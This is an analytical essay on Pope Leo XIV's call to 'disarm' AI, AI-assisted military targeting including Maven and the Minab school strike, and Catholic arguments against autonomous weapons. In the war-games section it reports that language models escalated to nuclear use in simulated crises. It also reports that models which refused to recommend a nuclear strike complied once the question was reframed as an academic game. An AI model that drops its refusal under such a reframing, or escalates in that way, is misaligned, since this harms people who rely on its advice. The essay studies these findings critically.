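On 14 May, the day before the date on the encyclical, Leo visited Sapienza University in Rome. In the English translation in Exaudi's *We are a desire, not an algorithm!*, he said that people cannot call rearmament "defense" when it raises tensions, takes money from schools and health care, and "enriches elites who care nothing for the common good". He wished the students a peace that is "both disarmed and disarming". For AI he used a milder verb than "disarm". He wanted people to monitor military and civilian systems "so that they do not remove responsibility from human choices",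 in the wording of the National Catholic Reporter's *Pope Leo warns against AI war tells students they are not algorithm* (2026).

Meeting organisers have since taken up "unarmed and disarming", a phrase that Mesa (2026), in *Pope Leo issues message of peace on Thanksgiving*, called close to a signature for Leo. From 14 to 16 July, the Vatican hosted more than 200 Nobel laureates, academics and innovators at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence, for an assembly on AI and nuclear war. Adibuah (2026), in *Pope's encyclical sparks Vatican summit on AI, nuclear disarmament*, reported on the opening day that the participants planned to draft a declaration for "an unarmed and disarming peace" in an age of AI and of nuclear and autonomous weapons. In that title, the phrase covers both arms control and the governance of digital technology.

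In October an interreligious meeting in Assisi used the same phrase as its title but had a different concern. It marked forty years since John Paul II brought religious leaders there to pray for peace. In his *Video Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* (2026), dated 27 October, Leo rejected both stockpiling arms to prevent war and using religion to justify fighting. "There is no such thing as a holy war", he said. He called prayer the "humble strength of believers", which may seem weak beside the powers of the world.

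Three days later, Leo XIV gave the AI scientists his most practical account of the word. He told them that some decisions must never be delegated, and mentioned people whose names end up on a list of suspects or in a border-control database and who risk being reduced to a piece of data. He said AI must be disarmed because such decisions, and the use of force, need human control. In the same sentence, he appealed to the states meeting in Geneva for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

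Leo does not always use the word "disarm" when he expresses the idea. At his general audience on 25 November, he warned against the arms race but did not use the word in the main address. The Catholic Standard published the address under a headline with the wrong date, *Full text of Pope Leo’s Nov. 26 general audience* (2026). In it, he repeated the Second Vatican Council's appeal to convert "minds and hearts", accepted that governments have a right to legitimate defence, and quoted his encyclical on how easily people can use defensive digital tools to attack. A day later, Mesa reports, he wrote on X of a peace "capable of disarming armies and hearts".

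### What people lose by confusing the three senses

Leo uses "disarm" about weapons and hearts in the World Day of Peace message, the November address and the post on X. He uses it about AI as an instrument of domination in the encyclical's third chapter and at the encyclical's presentation. The October address to scientists connects this second sense with actual weapons. Leo seldom says which sense he means, and readers can misunderstand him in several ways.

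Leo had patients, job applicants and border-crossers in mind, as well as weapons, when he called for AI to be disarmed. Reading "disarm AI" as only "keep AI out of weapons" leaves those people out. Ignoring weapons may be a worse mistake, because a government could adopt fair rules for AI in hospitals, say that it was disarming AI, and go on buying weapons that choose their own targets.

Readers can also let the inward sense of "disarm" replace the political one. Cardinal Czerny, presenting the World Day of Peace message, described it as a meditation that "goes much deeper than policy or strategy" and locates peace first of all in the human heart. A government minister could agree with that without giving up any weapons. Leo's paragraph on treaties and institutions rules out this reading, but people who quote only the lines about the heart will miss it.

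Disarming AI also requires a different method from disarming a person. Goodness or trust may disarm a person by calming their fears. Leo insists that AI systems are tools and not persons, so kindness cannot disarm them. People have to do it through design, law and supervision. A change of heart matters for AI only in the people who build the systems, order them, or decide how to use them.

### Is the word too vague to guide policy?

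Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, found the encyclical's call to disarm AI "powerful" but objected that Leo doesn't distinguish between generative AI, which produces text, pictures or video, and other kinds. It pointed out that a chess program doesn't carry the same ethical weight as Google's video generator, or as Project Maven, a US military program that uses AI to help find targets. An official drafting a rule might similarly complain that "disarm AI" could mean almost anything.

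Leo's definition at the presentation partly answers this, because it classifies AI by how it is used. Under that definition, a chess program normally doesn't need disarming, because it doesn't dominate, exclude or kill anyone. Dividing AI into generative and other kinds would be a poor way to identify weapons anyway, since a system can recognize a tank in a photograph without generating anything.

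Leo's use of "disarm", read with his October address, gives clearer guidance on some decisions than on others. He clearly wants foreign ministries to work for a ban on weapons that kill without human control. For armies that use software to recommend targets, he sets a standard of effective, informed and responsible human control, but he does not specify how many minutes an officer needs or what the officer must be able to check. The same standard applies to border agencies. He dislikes the race among companies to train more powerful models, but he does not say at what point a company should stop.

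Leo XIV has proposed a policy programme, if only in outline. He told the scientists that many of the ethical principles are already known, but that institutions able to apply them are missing. He asked for shared standards, independent supervision and clear ways to hold people accountable. The Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) led with this demand.

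The complaint is therefore a fair criticism of the word alone, but a much less fair one of Leo's position on autonomous weapons. It is strongest about when AI would count as disarmed. Nuclear disarmament is complete when no warheads remain, and states could at least agree on what a ban on a defined class of autonomous weapons required. Leo has given no comparable test for whether a hospital's algorithm or a company's most powerful model has stopped being an instrument of domination.

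## How do machines come to share in decisions to kill?

Machines share in decisions to kill mostly by preparing them for the person who gives the order, as decision-support systems do. Some weapons also steer themselves to a target that a person has picked, and a few autonomous ones pick their own. At Sapienza in May 2026, Leo XIV said that events in Ukraine, Gaza and the Palestinian territories, Lebanon and Iran illustrate an "inhuman evolution" in the relationship between war and new technologies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pope Leo frames AI warfare as moral challenge in Rome speech* (2026).

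### From detection to the damage check

Armed forces call the sequence of finding, identifying and striking targets the "kill chain", according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The best-documented software for it is the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir built for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 by using computers to search drone video. Most of what follows comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

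An attack begins with detection. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into Maven. Computer-vision models search video and satellite images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. People decide where to send the drones, but they can't watch all the footage. A satellite company's technology chief told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Analysts therefore tend to look where the software has drawn a box, and perhaps nobody looks at what it missed.

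Next, analysts establish what the object is by confirming or correcting the software's label. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, that put Maven's accuracy at roughly 60%, against 84% for human analysts, and at under 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS reports that the system has improved dramatically since 2024. But even when software can recognise a building from above, the images may not show whether soldiers or children are inside, and for that both software and analysts depend on records.

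Maven then helps turn confirmed objects into a list. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officers can ask for targets of a certain type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and have the software rank them by importance. Anthropic's large language model, Claude, has done part of this work since late 2024, although the company and the Pentagon fell out in 2026 over its terms of use. Katrina Manson, a journalist whose book on Maven came out in 2026, says language models raised the system's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 (GZERO Media, 2026). Officers still decide which kinds of target matter and which entries to pursue.

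For each target, the software compares the aircraft and missiles within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel, and a user picks one. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Guardian report that the system also takes into account weapon stocks and past performance, and uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. If that is right, software has a part in judging whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, which international humanitarian law leaves to commanders. It isn't clear how much weight anyone gives its evaluation.

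The user can then order the strike from the same screen. In a briefing on 11 March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. He didn't say how long they take or what they look at before deciding.

After the strike, people watch the effects on drone or satellite feeds. Klare writes that the software can also review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. A mistaken report that a launcher survived could therefore put the site back on the target list, unless a person notices the error.

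Maven makes targeting much faster. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using it matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If that is right, the software mostly replaced clerical work and could give people more time to think about each target. Commanders can also use the saved time to attack more targets, as they did in Iran.

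### Weapons that finish an attack, and weapons that choose

Ukraine uses decision-support systems called Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which combine battlefield data and make recommendations. Its drones also automate the last stage of an attack, which Maven doesn't. With the guidance now common in small attack drones, an operator flies the drone towards a vehicle and marks the vehicle on the video. Software then tracks it and steers the drone for the last stretch, even if jamming has cut the radio link. The operator still chooses the target, but loses the chance to call off the attack if a civilian car pulls alongside or the software starts tracking the wrong object.

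These systems are less capable than their publicity suggests. Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Air Force Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets", because the rest are camouflaged. In April, Ukraine announced that it had taken a Russian position using only robots for the first time in the war. Volodymyr Zelensky said that robots had gone into the most dangerous areas in place of soldiers more than 22,000 times. Neither statement shows that a machine chose whom to attack, because a soldier can drive a ground robot by remote control.

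Weapons that choose their own targets predate the current AI boom. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, circles over an area and dives on any radar whose signal matches one in its library. Some air-defence systems can fire automatically at whatever they classify as an incoming missile. In each case a person selects the area, the time and the type of target, and the machine selects the individual target. This can go wrong even with targets as distinctive as missiles. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. The crews' standard practice was to leave the automated settings on.

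The evidence that such weapons have hunted people is weaker. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, programmed to attack without a data link, against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel did not say that any of the drones had killed someone without an operator's approval, and the manufacturer said an operator must approve each attack.

### What happened in Gaza is still in dispute

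Israel has used two decision-support systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to generate targeting recommendations and search databases of suspected fighters. In April 2024 the magazine +972, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. The magazine also reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male, although they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

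Later evidence has weakened part of the magazine's account. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, judge that the early claim about checks lasting seconds was "likely incorrect", citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024. They think the results reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept under their rules of engagement. They say this in a footnote and leave the wider controversy aside, so it does little to settle what individual officers did. In both accounts, though, people decided how sure the army had to be before it bombed a house.

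### A screening system in an invented city

To see why that choice matters, suppose that software screens 1,000,000 adults, of whom 10,000 are fighters. It finds 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Civilians | 9,900 | 980,100 |

The software classifies 98.9% of the adults correctly, so an official could truthfully advertise it as 98.9% accurate. Yet 52% of the people it flags are civilians, because civilians outnumber fighters by 99 to one and even a small share of them is a large number. If only 1,000 fighters lived in the city, the same software would flag 900 of them and 9,990 civilians, so about 92% of the people flagged would be civilians.

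Human review could correct this if reviewers had time and independent information. Checking all 18,900 names takes 105 hours at 20 seconds each, and 9,450 hours at 30 minutes each. A team of 20 could finish the quick check in one working day, but the slower one would take 59 eight-hour days, by which time many of the fighters would have moved. An army under pressure to act within a week therefore has to hire hundreds of reviewers, flag fewer people, or approve names that nobody has properly examined. Commanders make this choice before any officer reviews a name.

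### Iran and the school at Minab

According to Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, Central Command first acknowledged in February 2024 that machine learning had helped identify targets for particular strikes, in Iraq and Syria. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty from those strikes. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before Maven. By the White House's count, the total passed 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

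One target on the first day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and other reports give figures from 150 to 175. At least 123 of the dead were children. The building had once belonged to a military base, and Chennamkulath explains in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) that American intelligence records had not been updated to reflect the change. US investigators concluded early on that American forces were probably responsible, but the US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility in September, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

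Accounts of AI's part in the strike have changed. In March officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) noted that nobody had confirmed whether AI was involved. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. By May, Klare was citing a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

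In September, Bloomberg published an investigation of the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, based on accounts from officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. Erfan (2026) mentions only AI in the headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but the newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's report lists flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). When the retired general David Petraeus said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision, the Pentagon had still not published its review.

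These accounts conflict less than the headlines do. People failed to update a record, software probably proposed a target based on it, and people approved the proposal. Semafor reports that public information showed a school there, and that satellite images revealed new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers who had only the outdated file, and no older image for comparison, would have had little reason to doubt the target. Human approval adds little protection when the reviewer relies on the same wrong record as the software.

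*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with a 2015 US strike on an Afghan medical facility, which killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 US strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military has long been able to make such errors without Maven. Maven increases the number of targets that can pass through one neglected database in a day and reduces the time spent on each.

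AI could also have helped to prevent the strike. Some targeting experts suggested to the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with a public map might have flagged the school for a person to check, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence. That may well catch outdated records, but officers will then depend on software to detect when other software is unreliable.

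### Do people defer to machine advice?

Researchers call excessive reliance on a machine "automation bias", and the habit of rejecting good machine advice "algorithm aversion". Both have led to deaths. The Patriot accidents are an example of automation bias. As an example of algorithm aversion, Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the ship's computer's correct identification.

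The largest experiment on this in a military setting is Horowitz and Kahn's, with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the advice to either an AI or a human analyst and randomly made it right or wrong. Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. The estimated chance of switching on an AI's advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Trust in AI seems to rise with a little knowledge and fall with a lot, although the differences are modest. Switching is an imperfect measure of bias, because the advice was sometimes right.

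In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could verify the answer by eye. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8% of cases and civilians in 18%. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch answers when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but whether the adviser was an AI made little difference to them. Both groups rejected correct AI advice and kept their own wrong answer much more often than they followed bad advice.

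This supports the view that training helps, but it doesn't show that training was the cause. The cadets volunteered, knew more about AI to begin with, and were better at spotting aircraft in practice (77% correct against 52%). The civilians had taken the test three years earlier. Neither group was tired, under fire or working through hundreds of names.

The test also differs from Maven in that participants formed their own opinion before getting the machine's answer, whereas an analyst using Maven often starts with a yellow box already on the screen. Participants could also see the aircraft, while the reviewers of the Minab file may have had nothing independent to look at. Both differences suggest that people in a real operations room could defer to the machine more than participants did. So does an earlier finding, reported by Kahn and colleagues, that people make more such errors when automation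 is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies.

### Language models in war games

Language models can also influence a decision to kill at a much higher level, by advising leaders during a crisis. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use, but a model advising those humans can still shape what they think their options are.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude Sonnet 4 reached at least tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller weapons, in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without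 a deadline and in all of its games with one. All-out war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the game randomly replaced its move with a harsher one to simulate accidents.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, had less alarming results. It put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, although they chose to threaten it in 8% to 22% of answers. The models' inconsistency is more worrying for anyone who wants advice from them. When the researchers asked a model the same crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions, and for 24% it mixed nuclear and non-nuclear options. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers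 when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, which may reflect what their training data contained about the two countries' policies.

Part of the gap between the studies comes from the method of counting. Payne counted by game, and games lasted nearly 16 turns on average. A model with an independent 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in about 27% of games that long. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up. Payne's models faced an opponent who was also escalating, while Jensen and colleagues asked single multiple-choice questions with no opponent.

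Neither study had humans play the same scenarios, so neither can show that the models are more warlike than people would be. The models may also act differently in a game than they would in a real crisis. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models. Several refused to answer when asked simply whether to launch, but all of them took part once the researchers presented the question as a move in an academic game, in which a launch wins outright. Jensen and colleagues note that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. A leader shouldn't rely on an adviser whose view of nuclear war depends on the language used, however often it recommends a strike on average.

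### Where "delegation" fits the facts

Leo's phrase about decisions "increasingly entrusted to machines" best describes the start of the chain. In the invented city, software dismisses 981,100 people and puts 18,900 in danger before a person has considered any of them. The software determines whose deaths officers will be asked to consider, though no officer orders a death at that stage. At 5,000 targets a day, it is hard to believe that people are looking closely at every one.

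The phrase also fits a weapon that searches an area and attacks whatever matches its target description. It fits an officer who approves a name in seconds with no other source of information, if that is what happened in Gaza. Such approval is only formally a decision. A useful test would be how often reviewers reject the software's proposals, and on what evidence, but armies seldom publish such figures.

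"Delegation" is too strong a word for a drone following a vehicle that its operator has marked, because the operator has already decided to destroy the vehicle. The word also goes beyond the public evidence on Iran, where by every official account a person approved each strike. The known errors at Minab began with a record that people had neglected, so saying that AI bombed the school would excuse those who kept the record, cut the staff and set the pace.

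Leo's accusation in January that politicians and commanders use machines to shirk responsibility is harder to support. They say they want speed, and that best explains what they have bought. Cooper insisted that people, not a machine, had made the choices in Iran. Yet eight months after Minab, no one in the chain of command had publicly answered for the decision.

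## Why does the Church say a machine may not decide to kill?

The Catholic Church holds that deciding to kill someone requires moral judgment, which no machine is capable of. Leo XIV set out the argument in paragraphs 197 to 200 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. His central objection would apply even to a weapon that never made mistakes, while most criticism of targeting software, including most of what journalists wrote about Minab, is about mistakes.

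### The argument in steps

USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), a summary by the US bishops' conference, quotes the key sentences. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument goes like this:

1. To kill a person deliberately is to make a moral judgment about that person.
2. Moral judgment takes conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of the other as a person.
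3. An AI system has none of these and can only calculate.
4. Nobody may entrust a decision to something that can't make the judgment it calls for, at least when the result is death or can't be undone.
5. So nobody may entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to an AI system.

Leo states the second step and the conclusion in almost these words. He also writes part of the third step, that moral judgment "cannot be reduced to calculation". The Holy See supplied the rest, that machines "can make only calculations", in a paper dated 19 November 2026 for the Geneva weapons conference, quoted in Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026).

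The fourth step is the most questionable, because people already trust their lives to machines that have no conscience, such as a train's automatic brake. Leo could answer that engineers build a brake to prevent deaths and a weapon to cause them. That seems right, but then the argument depends on what kind of decision killing is, as well as on what machines lack.

*Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on AI from the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture, links conscience to responsibility and describes a moral agent as someone who "exercises freedom in his or her decisions and accepts their consequences". A machine can produce the same output as a conscientious officer, but it can't regret the result, stand trial for it or refuse to repeat it.

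Recognizing the other as a person is harder to define. George Orwell described an example in his essay "Looking Back on the Spanish War". He was sniping at the enemy trenches when a half-dressed man ran along the top of one, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't fire, partly because of the trousers. The laws of war would have allowed him to shoot, and a list of legitimate targets would have included the man. Orwell held back because he saw a fellow creature, though no rule required him to see the man that way.

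The example also shows a weakness in the argument. Artillery crews and bomber pilots rarely see the people they kill, so if killing is wrong unless the killer recognises the victim, much of modern warfare was already wrong before automation. Leo accepts part of this when he writes that any technology that allows attacks "without seeing the face of human beings" lowers the moral threshold of conflict. But this is a separate argument about consequences, namely that leaders will fight more readily when killing is remote and easy, and it applies to a remotely flown drone as much as to an autonomous one.

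### What Leo took from earlier Vatican statements

The Holy See was already making part of this case in Geneva in 2013. Tomasi (2013), in *Statement by H.E. Archbishop Silvano M. Tomasi*, told states that the most critical problem was that pre-programmed machines can't make moral judgments. He also said that autonomous weapons and drones, although distinct, "share much the same humanitarian implications". The US bishops' conference now separates the two more sharply, because a drone pilot can still choose not to fire. A later Vatican representative, Ivan Jurkovič, worried about the societies that use such weapons, saying that warfare detached from human agency would put "the humanity of our societies" in question, according to Glatz, in *Vatican official*.

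Francis made the best-known contribution to this argument on 14 June 2024, when he addressed the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies. In the speech, published in the Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024), he distinguished a choice from a decision. A machine chooses when it picks one of several options by fixed criteria or statistical inference. A person can also decide, which means weighing the purpose of each option and their obligations to the people affected. Francis compared this to *phronesis*, the Greek philosophers' word for practical wisdom.

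Francis gave the example of software that some judges use to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend if allowed to serve the sentence at home. The software relies on categories such as the type of offence and behaviour in prison, but Francis said human beings are "capable of surprising us". The same is true in war, where a man who has carried a rifle every day for a month may be walking across a field to surrender.

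Francis called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and added, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." He had just distinguished choosing, which machines can do, from deciding, which only people can do. By forbidding machines even to choose, he ruled out an arrangement in which a commander decides whom an army is fighting and a machine picks the individuals. He didn't say why that arrangement would be wrong.

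Balestrero (2024), in *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*, took the distinction to the Geneva talks that August and strengthened the claim about machines, saying that human moral judgment "cannot be replicated by any set of algorithms, no matter how complex". The following January, *Antiqua et nova* repeated Francis's sentence about taking life. It added that people must be accountable at each stage of a decision made with AI, and that autonomous weapons make war easier to start, which works against the principle that war is a last resort. Both points reappear in Leo's encyclical.

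Leo's clearest addition is recognition of the other as a person. Francis did not list it as a condition in his G7 address, and the paragraphs on weapons in *Antiqua et nova* do not mention it. The note makes a similar point about chatbots, saying that true empathy requires the ability to "recognize another's irreducible uniqueness", and Leo applied much the same idea to killing.

### Applying the criteria to two weapons

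Leo gives three criteria for judging the military use of AI. The chain of responsibility must be identifiable, people must have time for judgment, and civilians must be protected. He also requires that people be able to reconstruct how a decision was made, that humans keep effective control of lethal force, and that states agree on an international framework.

Reconstructing a decision can mean tracing what happened or explaining why the software gave the answer it did. After a strike like the one at Minab, a good log would show which record the software used, what appeared on the reviewer's screen, who approved the target and after how many seconds. Any army could keep such a log. Explaining why a neural network flagged a particular building is much harder, and the Vatican acknowledged in its 2025 note that deep networks make it difficult to understand how a system reached its answer. Investigators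 can assign responsibility with the log alone, but they may not be able to prevent the next error if they don't know why the network made this one.

The criteria give quite different results for a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles and for a drone that searches an area for people to attack.

| | Ship's gun | Searching drone |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of responsibility | The captain turns on automatic fire and answers for it | A commander launches the drone, other people wrote the target description, and nobody picked the victim |
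| Time for judgment | Seconds once a missile appears, but hours beforehand to decide when automatic fire is allowed | Plenty before launch, none once a particular person comes into view |
| Protection of civilians | Good on the open sea, worse near a busy port or an air route | Depends on telling a fighter from a farmer, and an armed fighter from one who is surrendering |

A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 1.5 kilometres to a ship in five seconds. If an officer had to approve every defensive shot, the missile would often hit first. But a general rule set in advance by the captain is good enough, because incoming missiles are all alike in the one respect that matters morally, which is that nobody is inside them.

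The gun can fire at the wrong target. In 1996 the automatic gun on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American attack aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members survived. Investigators found that an officer had ordered the gun to fire before the aircraft was out of the way. The case fits Leo's first criterion well, since the Navy could identify the person who made the mistake.

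People vary more than missiles do, so a rule written before launch works badly for the drone. The drone may search for adults carrying rifles, but a shepherd may carry a rifle too, and the law protects fighters who are wounded or trying to surrender. A determined army could still meet two of the criteria on paper by naming the commander as responsible for every death and using the drone only on a stretch of front that civilians had left months before, but it couldn't give anyone time to judge the person the drone was about to kill.

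The Holy See's proposed ban would cover this drone even on an empty front. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes the Holy See's call to prohibit weapons that "target human beings" or that can be expected to cause accidental casualties. The ban would not normally cover the gun, but the Holy See wants states to regulate whatever they don't prohibit, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026).

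The Harpy, Israel's radar-hunting weapon, falls between the two. Its target is a machine, but a radar usually has a crew. It is unclear whether the Harpy targets human beings in the Holy See's sense, or whether the crew's deaths count as accidental when everyone expected the crew to be there. By Leo's criteria, the Harpy is better than the drone, because a military radar is easier to identify than a fighter. It is worse than the gun, because people may well die without anyone having considered whether they should.

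### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known case for autonomous weapons in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He started with how badly soldiers behave. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About a tenth said they had unnecessarily hit a non-combatant or damaged property.

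Arkin argued that a robot could do better than a human soldier. He reasoned that it has no fear of dying, so it can hold its fire until the target is certain. It also has no desire to avenge a dead friend, and it needn't ignore evidence that contradicts its earlier assessment. He proposed an "ethical governor", software placed between the targeting system and the weapon. The governor checks each proposed attack against prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the mission's orders, and blocks any attack that violates one. It then estimates the harm to civilians from each available weapon and searches for an option in which that harm isn't excessive.

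He expected robots to be imperfect but to make fewer unlawful attacks than people do, and he supported a moratorium until someone had shown that they could meet that standard. The Holy See also wants a moratorium, but as a step towards a ban that would apply however well the weapons perform.

The Holy See rejects Arkin's claim. According to InfoVaticana, it holds that distinguishing civilians from fighters and judging whether harm is proportionate both require "unique and irreplaceable human virtues". Its delegate told a UN meeting, in the *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies*, that autonomous weapons can never be "morally responsible subjects" capable of complying with international law.

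This confuses following a rule with understanding or respecting it. A speed limiter keeps a lorry within the law without any respect for the law, and a weapon that never fires at a civilian complies with the rule on distinction whether or not it knows what a civilian is. Arkin has the stronger argument on this point, and experiments could show how well machines comply. His claim remains unproven, however, because no army has published a fair comparison of autonomous weapons with soldiers in the same conditions.

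Proportionality is different because an attacker has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and there is no agreed way to weigh the destruction of a bridge against civilian lives. If a programmer enters a figure, the programmer has made a moral judgment, possibly years before the attack and without knowing which bridge it would apply to. A learning system could instead imitate the past judgments of experienced commanders. That might produce sensible answers, but it would also copy their habits, including any tolerance for civilian deaths that they should have questioned.

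Suppose Arkin is right, and soldiers wrongly kill ten civilians in every 100 attacks while machines wrongly kill four. A state that kept human soldiers on principle would then accept six extra civilian deaths per 100 attacks. This is the most serious drawback of the Church's position, and appeals to human dignity don't remove it, because the six civilians who would die also have dignity.

Leo's point about the threshold of conflict is a partial answer. If autonomous weapons are cheap and risk no soldiers, armies may use them more. At the rates above, machines would kill more civilians in total once the number of attacks rose beyond two and a half times its old level. That is plausible, given how much faster targeting software let the United States strike in Iran. But it is a prediction, and the objection wouldn't apply to a government that kept the number of attacks down. To object even then,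 the Church has to say that some ways of killing are wrong even when they save lives. Catholic ethics could support such a claim, since it forbids deliberately killing an innocent person for any purpose, but attacking an enemy fighter with an autonomous weapon isn't obviously a case of that.

The Church could easily accept one part of Arkin's design, a governor that can only block attacks, if it were fitted to a weapon that a person controls. It would prevent some unlawful killings without making any decision to kill. Most of the benefit Arkin promised comes from restraint, so this arrangement may provide much of it.

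### Who answers when the machine gets it wrong?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised a different problem in "Killer Robots" (2007). He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. In his example, the aircraft attacks for reasons of its own, not because of a simple malfunction. Sparrow asked who could fairly be blamed.

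Sparrow considered holding the programmers responsible, but they may have warned that the system could attack the wrong people, and they can't predict what it will do after it has learned from experience. The commander sent the aircraft but didn't choose the column as its target. The machine did, but nobody can meaningfully punish a machine, because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that someone must be justly responsible for deaths in war, because fighters owe their enemies at least that much. If nobody is, he argued, armies shouldn't use the weapon. Philosophers now call this absence of a responsible person the responsibility gap.

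Marcus Schulzke replied in 2013 that armies already spread responsibility across a chain of command. A general answers for soldiers without being able to predict everything they do, and could answer for machines on similar terms. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller went further in "Just War and Robots' Killings" (2016). Engineers build bridges to an agreed tolerance, and when a sound bridge falls in a freak storm, there may be nobody to blame. Simpson and Müller thought a state could set a tolerance for weapons too. They considered it most important that the weapon share out risk fairly, since it would be unjust to spare soldiers by putting civilians in more danger.

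A state could also pass a law making the commander liable for whatever the weapon does. This would close the gap legally, but it might punish someone who had taken every reasonable precaution. Whether that is fair depends on how much the commander could have known. Liability is easier to defend if the commander had good test results and was free to refuse the weapon.

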